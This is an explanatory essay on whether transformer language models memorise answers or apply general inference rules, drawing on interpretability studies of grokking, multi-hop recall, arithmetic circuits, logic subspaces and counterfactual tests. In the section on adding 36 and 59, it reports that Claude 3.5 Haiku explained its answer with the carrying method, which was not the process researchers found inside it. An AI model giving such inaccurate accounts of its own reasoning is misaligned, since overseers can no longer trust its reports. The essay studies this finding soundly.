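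After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training items correctly, but at most 9.2% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was almost always right on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. Its accuracy on combinations of the set-aside facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

To find out how the model worked, Wang and colleagues replaced one of its internal states with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers identified the intermediate person, Michelle, and the upper layers used her to find the year. Before grokking, changing the state that represented Michelle had very little effect on the answer, so the model was apparently going straight from the whole question to a memorised year.

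The two-stage method also needs much less storage than memorising. In the main experiment, the model trained on about 274,000 combinations, or 7.2 for each fact that was not set aside. Memorising these and the 40,000 facts would take about 314,000 entries. The two-stage method takes at most 80,000, because each fact needs no more than one copy in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Raising the ratio of combinations to facts increases the storage that memorising needs relative to the two-stage method. It also made generalisation come sooner, while adding more data at the same ratio did not.

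The model fails with the set-aside facts because it lacks the second copies it needs in its upper layers. Training did not reward copying a fact there if that fact never came second in a combination. The model passes results from one stage to the next in the same way for many people and relations, but each stage still relies on looking up particular stored facts.

Comparing two facts had a different result. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to identify which of two entities was younger. After grokking, the model could also compare facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. It retrieved both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. Both tasks combine two facts, but generalisation differed because of where in the network the model had to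 find them.

Later work has narrowed down the failure. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), models could use a set-aside fact in the first lookup but never in the second. The paper calls even that success illusory, because it occurred only when the fact's internal representation happened to resemble those of facts the model had practised combining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tried a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once so that both lookups can use the same stored facts. This improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. The paper notes that in earlier work by Yao and colleagues, models that learned to write down the middle step came close to 100%. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) instead presented individual facts during training in the positions that the second lookup uses, and reports that models could then combine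 facts they had seen only in isolation. The earlier failure therefore does not seem to be a fixed limit of the transformer.

Grokking may matter less than Wang and colleagues thought. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) argues that long training and the two-stage method need not go together, and that even models that have not grokked follow the same path for familiar facts. If so, long training may extend the path to more facts rather than create it.

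### Rules beneath memorised errors

In modular addition, the rule replaced the memorised answers because both gave the same outputs on the training pairs. If a training answer is wrong, no rule for addition will reproduce it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers after changing 5% of the training answers to random wrong ones.

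The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers, the reverse of the order in grokking. By about step 4,000, it gave the correct sum for nearly all the training problems that had been given wrong answers, although it had never seen the correct answers to those problems. It began to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and eventually reproduced almost all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

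The model could have done this by skipping the addition whenever it recognised a corrupted problem. To check, Du and colleagues converted each layer's activations into scores for possible answers, as Haviv and colleagues had done with idioms, and looked at the first digit of each answer. After the third of the four layers, the top-scoring digit was correct for about half of the corrupted problems and matched the memorised answer for about 10%. After the last layer, it was the memorised digit almost every time. The model was still computing the correct answer and then replacing it with the memorised one.

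For 3536 + 4028, the model had memorised 6108 instead of 7564. One unit had been strongly active for sums in certain ranges, including this one. After memorisation, its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of activation stayed much the same. Replacing such units' activations with those from before memorisation sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers but hardly affected performance on new problems.

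A second experiment used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model would not need to work out who Adam's mentor is to recall a memorised wrong answer. Yet removing information about the mentor from the model's activations made it substantially worse at recalling that answer, so the memorised answer depended on a step of the general procedure. An experimenter who saw only the output would have called the whole process recall.

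*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that arithmetic networks can recover the rule internally even when about 80% of the labels are noisy, although having to fit those labels suppresses it in the output. Merullo and colleagues' image classifier had a similar ability, hidden by training on random labels. Whether memorised items disappear therefore depends partly on whether training still requires them. Weight decay can remove them if the rule gives the same answers, but otherwise the network needs both.

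### Knights and knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in language models already trained on ordinary text. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knaves". Bob can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. So he is a knave, and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight. Someone who had only memorised the original answer would get the new puzzle wrong.

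The researchers measured memorisation by making small changes like this one:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 950 of 1,000 puzzles but only 450 of those after the change, its score is 0.5. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini further on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, and the models scored around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changes to the logic reduced accuracy more than changes to the wording. When they redefined knights as liars, the models got almost every puzzle wrong.

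Unreliable reasoning can also raise the score. A model with a 70% chance of solving any puzzle would solve about 49% of puzzles both times, before and after the change, and would score 0.21 even if it had memorised nothing. But scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on test puzzles, which unreliable reasoning alone would not explain.

The same training also improved the models on new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with other numbers, even when the training data gave only the answers, without reasoning steps. After answer-only training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles of this kind, so memorising the training puzzles could not explain this result.

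Memorisation and generalisation grew together. That may sound contradictory, but a model could go from solving 200 of 1,000 training puzzles, 40 of them robustly, to solving 900, 540 of them robustly. Its memorisation score would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, while the share of its solutions that survived a change would rise from 20% to 60%. (These numbers are invented, but the score and the share moved in these directions in Llama3-8B.)

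Llama3-8B improved even when every training puzzle had a wrong answer. The wrong answers still identified some of the people correctly, which may have been enough to learn from. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its training answers were wrong, but did when no more than half were. After training Llama3-8B on answers alone, Xie and colleagues could use its internal activations to distinguish true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. This makes it more likely that the model had learned something about the logic, but they did not trace a procedure from the statements to the answer the way Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

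### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that ordinary gradient descent can produce a general procedure. They also allow tests that would be inconclusive in a large model. If a large model correctly combines two real facts, the combination may have been in its training data. Du and colleagues say this is why an earlier study of real-world facts could not reach a firm conclusion.

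But we can learn little from these results about how often large models learn rules. Nanda and colleagues' network needed thousands of passes through a small set of pairs, whereas developers usually train large models on most texts only a few times. Modular addition also has one short rule with no exceptions, and the network had nothing else to learn. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

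The ratio of combinations to facts in ordinary text may also be unfavourable for grokking. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) reports grokking with real-world facts and concludes that it is not confined to toy datasets, but the researchers had to add artificial data to get the right ratio. Their result supports Wang and colleagues' claim that this ratio matters, but it is not evidence that grokking happens during ordinary training.

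### Training written steps away

Training can also remove the reasoning steps that a model writes out. Someone who multiplies 12 by 34 on paper might write 48 + 360 before 408. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024), the researchers first trained a model to write such steps. They then deleted the steps from the training data, a few tokens at a time from the beginning, and kept training the model until it gave the answer without writing any steps.

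| Model and task | Steps written out | Steps trained away | Never trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit × 5-digit | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit × 9-digit | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, school maths problems | 68% | 51% | 38% |

For nine-digit numbers, the written steps had taken about 246 tokens, and removing them made the model 11 times faster. But the same model could not learn to work entirely without written steps on 11-digit numbers, and removing tokens too quickly made training fail.

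An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), compares this to people who have internalised a concept and leap directly to conclusions. Practice might produce such a leap by replacing the inference with an association, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest, or the steps might still happen without being written down.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication by Deng and colleagues' method and found that it still carried out the steps. It solved all 1,000 test problems, while a model of the same size trained only on problems and answers solved fewer than 1%. The training set contained 80,800 of the 81 million possible problems, about 0.1%, so the successful model can't have relied on stored answers.

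If the digits of the two numbers, starting from the units, are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, then the hundreds digit of the answer depends on a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂ plus the carry from earlier columns. In the successful model, each first-layer head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) attended to a pair of digits, such as a₁ and b₁. The model held information about their product at earlier positions in the text. For the hundreds digit, the second layer read from the positions with the relevant products. A simple readout could recover each column's running total much more accurately from the successful model's activations than from the failed model's.

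Bai and colleagues also trained a model to predict these running totals internally, without any written steps, and it reached 99% accuracy. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that an even simpler change, putting spaces between the digits, also helps. A small transformer trained without written steps got 89% of four-digit multiplications right with the spaces and 1% without them. The successful models represented the carry as an angle, and swapping this state between problems confirmed that they used it. Written steps are therefore one way to teach the procedure, but models can learn it without them.

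Whether the compiled step is an inference depends on the account. In Shea's terms, the procedure Bai and colleagues found is non-content-specific because it combines all digits in the same way, even if it relies on a memorised table for products such as 7 × 8. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, multiplication would not be a bare inferential transition, whether written out or compiled, because its rule is not a logical one. Their account would apply better to a model that had learned to go straight from "if P then Q" and P to Q. That step could still be an inference without any written reasoning if the same structure-sensitive procedure ran inside the model, because they do not require the thinker to be aware of the inference. It would no longer be one if training had replaced the procedure with separate links for familiar contents, even if the answers stayed the same.

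The model's output would not show which of these had happened. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the readable intermediate steps, and suggest looking for them in the activations, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication. Mistral's results on school maths problems are harder to interpret. It did better than it did without training on steps, but worse than when it wrote them out, so it may have absorbed some steps and learned shortcuts for others. *SIM-CoT* (2025) takes a different approach to hidden reasoning, supervising each internal step during training as well as the final answer. That gives researchers more reason to expect particular steps inside the model, but they would still need interventions to confirm that the answer depends on those steps.

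## Do large language models contain steps that work the same way for any content?

Bai and colleagues could read the running totals of a multiplication from their network's activations, but a network can hold information that it never uses. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. A probe might learn to detect whether a sentence contains the letter q even if this has no effect on what the model writes. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) therefore change a model's activations as well as reading them.

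An intervention is good evidence of a general step if it changes the answer in the way the rule predicts. For example, given the text "all blickets are daxes; Tom is a blicket; so Tom is a", experimenters could replace the internal representation of "daxes" with that of "wugs" and see whether the answer becomes "wug". Or they could leave the nouns alone and exchange their roles inside the network, which should make the answer "blicket". A drop in the probability of "dax" would not be enough, since almost any damage to the network could cause it. The intervention also has to work for many nouns, because a link between two particular words could produce the predicted answer in a single test.

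### Copying the next word

The simplest candidate for a general step is copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described attention heads that continue "A B … A" with "B". Suppose a text contains "blicket dax" and later "blicket" again. In an early layer, one head stores at the position of "dax" the fact that the previous token was "blicket". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "blicket" uses this information to attend to "dax" and raise its score as the next word.

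In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens to look for induction heads. They measured how strongly each head attended from each token to the one that had followed that token's previous occurrence. A model can't have stored a random sequence as a phrase, so a head that does well on this test is using the text in its context.

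This step passes Shea's test easily. Anyone who knows how an induction head continues "blicket dax … blicket" also knows how it continues any other repeated pair. The step also lets a network repeat arbitrary sequences, something Gallistel and King thought a learned mapping could not do.

It is harder to call an induction head's operation an inference. Hume thought that when we have often seen one thing followed by another, custom leads us to expect the second when we see the first. An induction head does something similar after a pair has occurred just once, but the pairing lasts only as long as the text does, and the weights don't change. So the network links two items because they appeared next to each other, as in association, and it uses the same procedure whatever the items are.

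Induction heads also copy words regardless of what the text means. After "Tom said the shop is open. In fact the shop is", an induction head would promote "open". In the blicket example, it would promote the wrong answer, because "so Tom is a" ends in "a", and "blicket" followed "a" earlier in the text. A model that answers "dax" must therefore somehow override simple copying.

### Variables and their values

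To get from "blicket" to "dax", a network has to keep track of what goes with what. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied this in a small transformer that they trained from scratch on short computer programs. A shortened example is:

k = 2; b = 7; j = k; w = j; what is w?

The answer is 2, because w leads to j, j to k, and k to 2. The real programs had 16 such assignments, with up to four steps between the question and the number, and other chains as distractors. After training on 450,000 programs, the network answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

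The model had no general method at first. It learned only to answer with a number and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because it gave the number on the program's first line. This worked surprisingly often because the researchers' program generator favoured long chains, which tend to start early in the program. Much later in training, accuracy rose to 99%.

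To find the later method, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a second program that differed only in the number at the start of the relevant chain. They copied activations from one run to the other and checked whether the answer became the new number. In programs that the first-line shortcut could not solve, the number moved layer by layer from the right-hand side of one assignment in the chain to the right-hand side of the next. One attention head took part in two successive steps of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses part of the procedure.

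The researchers also found that the network represented numbers and variable names separately. Ten directions in the activations carried the number, and 26 carried the name. Swapping only the number directions between programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. These swaps come close to the ideal test because they change the role and the filler independently.

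The finished network still used the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer usually moved the number straight to the end of the text without following the chain. The 99.9% score therefore came from two methods, only one of which was general. For chains of four assignments, the researchers could trace the number only through the second step, so the evidence is incomplete for the hardest programs. The programs also used only 26 letters and ten digits, all of which appeared many times in training.

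Large language models have to bind names to attributes in ordinary text, such as "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall". Wu and colleagues describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found a general mechanism for this in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. The model adds the same abstract label, called a binding ID, to its representations of "Alice" and "friendly", and a different label to those of "Bob" and "tall". When a question mentions Bob, the model can find Bob's label and then the attribute with the same label. The labels don't depend on the names, so the mechanism would work the same way for "Oleg" and "skittish". Davies and colleagues, whom Wu and colleagues also cite, traced the retrieval of variables' values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one feed-forward part.

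Binding makes reasoning about arbitrary things possible, but it is not the same as drawing a conclusion from premises. For example, someone who remembers that Bob is the tall one has kept track of what they read without inferring anything from it.

### Patterns of roles

Yang and colleagues went further and looked for a rule that operates on roles. They gave language models puzzles like this one, with random tokens:

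wug dax wug; fep zub fep; tiv mop …

The next word should be "tiv", because in both complete examples the last word repeats the first, a pattern called the ABA rule. If the examples were "wug dax dax" and "fep zub zub", the rule would be ABB and the answer "mop". Llama-3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, got 95% of such puzzles right.

The proposed mechanism has three stages. In early layers, attention heads at the last "wug" attend to the matching word and record its position in the example, which marks the last item as an A rather than a B. In middle layers, heads at the end of the text attend to the last item of each example and predict that the next item will also be an A. In later layers, other heads identify the word in the A role in the current example and retrieve it, giving "tiv".

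To test whether the early and middle heads represent roles, the researchers used pairs of texts in which the same word has different roles. "Wug" is the last item in both "wug dax wug" and "dax wug wug", but it repeats the first item in one and the second in the other. The first text ends with "tiv mop" and the second with "mop tiv", so the correct answer is "tiv" in both. If the researchers copy the role from the second text into the first, the model should answer "mop" instead. Neither text alone would produce that answer, so copying a stored answer from one text to the other can't explain it.

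The measure of an intervention's effect was the change in the gap between the two answers' scores. If "tiv" was 3 points ahead before the intervention and "mop" was 1 point ahead afterwards, the effect would be 4 points. Changing the role had an effect in the early and middle layers, at the positions the proposal predicted. Changing the word while keeping its role had an effect in later layers. The measure can be positive even if the original answer still scores higher, so the results show that the heads shift the scores in the predicted direction, but not that they always determine the answer.

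In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also switched off the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. The heads that predicted roles were mostly not ordinary induction heads, since the correlation between the two measures was only 0.13.

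There is also evidence against a perfectly general mechanism. The outputs of the role heads still contained some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably only approximates the procedure. They found similar mechanisms in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and on puzzles about letter strings and word analogies. But they note that different tasks may use different heads, so there may be several special-purpose mechanisms rather than one that handles any rule. GPT-2 models did badly on the puzzles and rarely had the early heads.

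### When training produces such rules

Some networks solve these puzzles without using roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. They then reversed the average internal difference between the two rules and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give.

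| Training data | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 200 puzzles | Near 0% |
| 100,000 puzzles | 100% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Each word is always A or always B | Near 0% |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% |

The networks that saw only 200 puzzles failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. But when each word always had the same role, networks still solved new puzzles of the same sort almost perfectly, apparently by learning which words were As and which were Bs. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with 10,000 words could still solve the puzzles. Some networks with small vocabularies also switched to using roles after much longer training, much as in grokking.

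Success on new examples is therefore not enough to show that a network uses a general rule. These results also suggest that training favours a rule about roles when the same words keep appearing in different roles. In ordinary language, names can be the subject or object of almost any verb, but "every cloud has a silver" has only one likely continuation. A model trained on such text would plausibly learn both steps that apply a general rule and steps tied to particular phrases.

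Li and Webb also found that a plain feed-forward network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100%, so attention is not necessary for this kind of rule, at least when every puzzle has five tokens in fixed positions. Their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in large models and applied the rule in a different way. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract pattern, and describes this as a form of symbolic inference. That description is generous, because continuing "tiv mop" with "tiv" follows a pattern, but continuing it with "mop" would not contradict anything in the text.

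### Logical conclusions

Logic is a more direct test. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) studied how models complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, but copying what came after "A are" would give B. They found a circuit that suppresses B, the term the premises share, so that the model answers C. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the argument forms that the models handled reasonably well. Other attention heads, which carried knowledge about the world, partly interfered with it.

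The circuit suppresses the shared term whatever the nouns are, but this may not be inference. C is also the only term that occurs just once in this argument, so the circuit resembles the crude preference for a rare noun in the blicket example. Adding an irrelevant premise would again help to distinguish inference from that preference.

Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B to judge arguments rather than complete them. Each argument had a rule (such as "If the cube is little, then it is yellow"), a fact and a conclusion.

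| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The cube is little | It is yellow | Yes |
| The cube is not little | It is not yellow | No |
| The cube is yellow | It is little | No |
| The cube is not yellow | It is not little | Yes |

This task is well designed because the model has to combine which half of the rule the fact concerns with whether the fact affirms or denies that half. Knowing only one of these would give the right verdict half the time. The researchers also included rules with negative conclusions, so that counting the word "not" would not help.

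They then searched for the smallest part of a layer's activations that the task needs. Qwen3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The researchers kept the point's position along a few directions and set it to an average along all the others:

new activation = average + UUᵀ(activation − average)

The columns of U are the directions they kept. They adjusted U until the reduced model's answers were as close as possible to the original's. They also tried removing those directions and keeping everything else. Two directions were enough in layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough in layer 21 of Gemma. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two models.

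| Arguments | Intact model | Only these directions kept | These directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| New sentence patterns | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Nonsense words | 97% | 96% | 51% |

Removing the directions reduced the models to guessing on logic but hardly affected factual questions, memory for word lists, simple multiplication or the prediction of ordinary text. Keeping only those directions had the opposite effect. The researchers used English words to find the directions, so the results for nonsense words are good evidence that the relevant information does not depend on vocabulary.

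But one direction may be too little to implement a reasoning process. The task has only two answers, so a single number is enough to represent whether an argument is valid. The chosen layers are also close to where probes could first detect that verdict. Since the intervention leaves all earlier layers intact, the reasoning may already have happened there, and the directions may only pass on the result. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that removing these directions did not affect other tasks with the same answer labels, so the directions do not simply represent the output "1" or "2". They could still represent only the verdict about validity. However, Gemma's activations formed clusters for different forms of argument, which suggests that they contained at least some information beyond the verdict.

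Keeping the directions and removing them both affected performance on a task that required chains of up to three deductions about invented categories, so it is unclear how far the same directions support longer arguments. Judging an argument also differs from drawing its conclusion. Carroll's tortoise could presumably have marked the rain argument "valid" on a test without concluding that the streets were wet.

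### Moving a model towards abstract logic

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make models reason more abstractly. Language models tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. The researchers wrote each argument in two versions, one with real words ("All flowers need water") and one with letters ("All X need Y"). They trained small added networks to predict a model's activations for the letter version from its activations for the word version. They then mixed these predicted activations into several middle layers while the model processed the argument, without changing its weights.

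Their score combines accuracy with resistance to believability:

score = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. With equal numbers of each, a model that gets 95% right when they agree and 65% right when they conflict has an overall accuracy of 80% and a gap of 30 points, so it would score 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. The table gives averages for six models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

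| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1% | 97.0% |
| Six widely used languages, such as French and Chinese | 47.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 52.0% | 68.4% |

The added networks had trained only on English. Their success in Chinese suggests that the models represent arguments in similar ways across languages.

It is less clear that the models did the logic themselves. During training, the researchers pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same validity and pushed it away from one with the opposite validity. The added network could therefore have learned to determine validity itself and pass the result to the model. The data contained only 24 logical forms among 2,780 English examples, so the test arguments almost certainly repeated forms from training. In English, the altered models were 1.04 to 1.17 times as accurate on ordinary arguments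 as the unaltered models were on abstract ones. That would be surprising if the intervention had only given the models access to their own abstract reasoning.

The experiment suggests that the original activations contained enough information to judge the arguments, even when the models answered wrongly. In those cases, the models either did not work out the verdict or did not use it.

### From Dallas to Austin

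Many steps in language models combine general procedures with stored facts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of features, which are activation patterns that people can interpret. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested the results on the original model.

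Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento", and with ones for the Byzantine Empire, it became "Constantinople". The model was therefore using an intermediate step that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route only partly produced this answer.

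Do two chained recalls make an inference? Each recall is specific to its content, since knowing that Dallas is in Texas doesn't help the model find the state that contains Oakland. The connection between them is more general, because the model appears to look up the capital of whatever place is in the middle. The substitutions worked because the second step accepts different places. The request for a capital also matters, since an association with Texas alone could just as easily have led to another word, such as "cowboys".

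Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would require more than this, because a person who infers the answer has the thoughts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, and the conclusion follows from how those thoughts fit together. The features show that the model represents Texas, but not that it represents the claim that Dallas is in Texas. The cues "Texas" and "capital" might jointly call up "Austin", much as a crossword clue and a few letters call up a word. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

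Work on other two-hop questions suggests that the connection between the steps is not fully general. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found evidence of the two-step route in more than 80% of prompts for some types of relation, but the share varied widely between types. On average, they found substantial evidence for the first step, identifying the singer, but only moderate evidence for the second, using his identity to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

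In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) took questions that models got wrong and copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to do the second lookup. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This measure is generous because it counts the best of many attempts, but it supports the idea that models sometimes identify the intermediate person too late to use the layers that store the next fact.

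The hardest test used facts that models could not have seen combined. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models further on invented facts, with the two facts needed for each question in separate documents. The models could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step. Otherwise they did no better than chance, unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. A rule that applied to any two facts the model knew would not depend on where it had learned them. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may not fail in the same way.

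### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic has an exact general rule, but large models don't always use it the way people learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One route estimates the sum. The other finds its last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to ten neighbouring numbers, such as 88 to 97, the last digit determines the answer, because only 95 in that range ends in 5.

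The last-digit route works like a small table, with only 100 ordered pairs of final digits, all of which a network could memorise. Each entry is specific to one pair of digits but applies to any numbers with those endings, so the model doesn't need separate entries for 36 + 59 and 136 + 59. The same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number, though the text contained no explicit sum. When asked how it had got its answer, the model described the usual method of carrying the one, which was not what the researchers had found inside it.

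Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favourable conclusion about several other models, including Llama3-8B. They found that the models do arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single algorithm or a list of memorised sums. Individual units respond to simple patterns. One, for example, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to particular remainders or final digits. Each unit is too crude to give the answer alone, but many of them together make the right answer the most probable. Switching off the units that matched a problem's patterns reduced accuracy on that problem much more than switching off other units.

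Each of these heuristics covers many sums, so the models are not merely recalling memorized answers. But knowing how a model handles results between 150 and 180 doesn't tell us how it handles results between 700 and 730, because it uses different units for those. By Shea's test, that part of the process is content-specific. The modular addition network, by contrast, used the same few angles for every pair of numbers.

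The two studies may differ partly in how they describe the results. A last-digit table and a rough estimate are also heuristics, but they divide the problem in a way that could cover every two-digit sum. A collection of heuristics amounts to a general procedure if its parts fit together across the whole range. Accuracy on numbers that are rare in training would be better evidence of this than accuracy on common ones.

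### How far these steps count as inferences

Language models contain steps that come close to Shea's definition. An induction head copies any token, binding IDs can connect any name with any attribute, and the role heads handle words that the model has probably never seen together. These findings rest on interventions as well as on probes. But the steps are only relatively non-content-specific, because traces of the particular words remain and different tasks may need different heads. Two-hop recall and addition fit the definition only partly, because their general connections join stored pieces that each have to be learned.

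The rule-based account also requires constituents and a logical rule. Binding partly provides the constituents. If experimenters can exchange a name without changing the number attached to it, the network's state has parts that play separate roles, even though it is only a list of numbers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account doesn't obviously require those parts to be next to each other, as words are on a page.

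Logical rules are harder to find. Copying and continuing an ABA pattern are general procedures, but neither derives a conclusion from premises. The best candidate is the small network that read programs. If "=" means identity, the step from "w = j" and "j = 2" to "w = 2" is logically valid, and the network makes it for any of its letters. The network would then be making a bare inferential transition when it follows the chain, but not when it uses the first-line shortcut, even though its answers look the same. Programmers would object that "=" is an instruction to store a value, not a statement of identity.

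None of these studies both traced how a large model gets from the "if" and "then" parts of a conditional to a conclusion and swapped those parts during the process. Kean and Boix-Adsera's models accurately judged conditionals containing nonsense words, so they probably use a general procedure, but we don't know what it is. The circuit that suppresses the shared term comes closer to drawing a conclusion, though it may rely on how often each term occurs.

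A model may contain a logical rule even if content causes it to make mistakes, because something else may be interfering with the rule. Kim, Valentino and Freitas found separate attention heads that bring in knowledge of the world, which is the kind of interference that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account requires. To defend the rule this way, researchers would have to switch off those heads and find that the model then follows the rule whether or not the conclusion is believable.

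## Can a model's answers show whether it recalled or inferred?

Researchers need access to a model's internals to switch off attention heads or swap activations, but the companies behind the best-known models usually give outsiders only the answers. Much of the evidence about these models therefore comes from tests of behaviour. A typical test changes a problem's content or some familiar feature of its wording but keeps the rule needed to solve it. A model that follows the rule should do about as well as before, while one that relies on having seen the problem in training should do worse. Xie and colleagues used this method when they altered puzzles about knights and knaves.

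A riddle shows how such tests work. *Decoding Stumpers (2023)*, a comparison of language models and people, includes the well-known story of a father and son in a traffic accident. The father dies, and the surgeon about to operate on the boy cries out that he is the surgeon's own son. The original wording doesn't reveal the surgeon's sex, and the familiar answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Now suppose that the mother dies instead, and that the text describes the surgeon as the boy's father. The answer is now in the text, and the familiar answer is impossible.

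| How the model gets its answer | Original riddle | Altered riddle |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls the familiar answer | Mother | Mother |
| It works out the relationship from the text | Mother | Father |
| It takes the change for a slip and answers the original | Mother | Mother |
| It recalls the altered version from training | Mother | Father |

A model's answer to the original riddle can't distinguish between any of these explanations. Its answer to the altered riddle distinguishes recalling the familiar answer from working out the answer, but each answer still has two possible explanations.

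### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the procedure and changed the conventions it works under. They describe a task as a function:

answer = f_w(x)

"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function f of a question x and a set of conventions w, and tests models by changing w instead of just x, as ordinary tests do. In base 10, for example, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, nine is written as 10, so the same digits add up to 100: 7 + 2 makes nine, which gives 0 and a carried 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but memorised base-10 sums don't help with the second.

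The researchers designed 11 tasks on this principle. Models had to run programs in a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a retuned guitar, and reason from premises that contradict common sense. The researchers also asked easier questions to check that the models had understood the change, such as which number follows 18 in base 9. (It is 20.)

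GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 consistently did much worse on the altered versions. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstood instructions do not explain most of its failures. But the models still did better than chance on most tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version usually did better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

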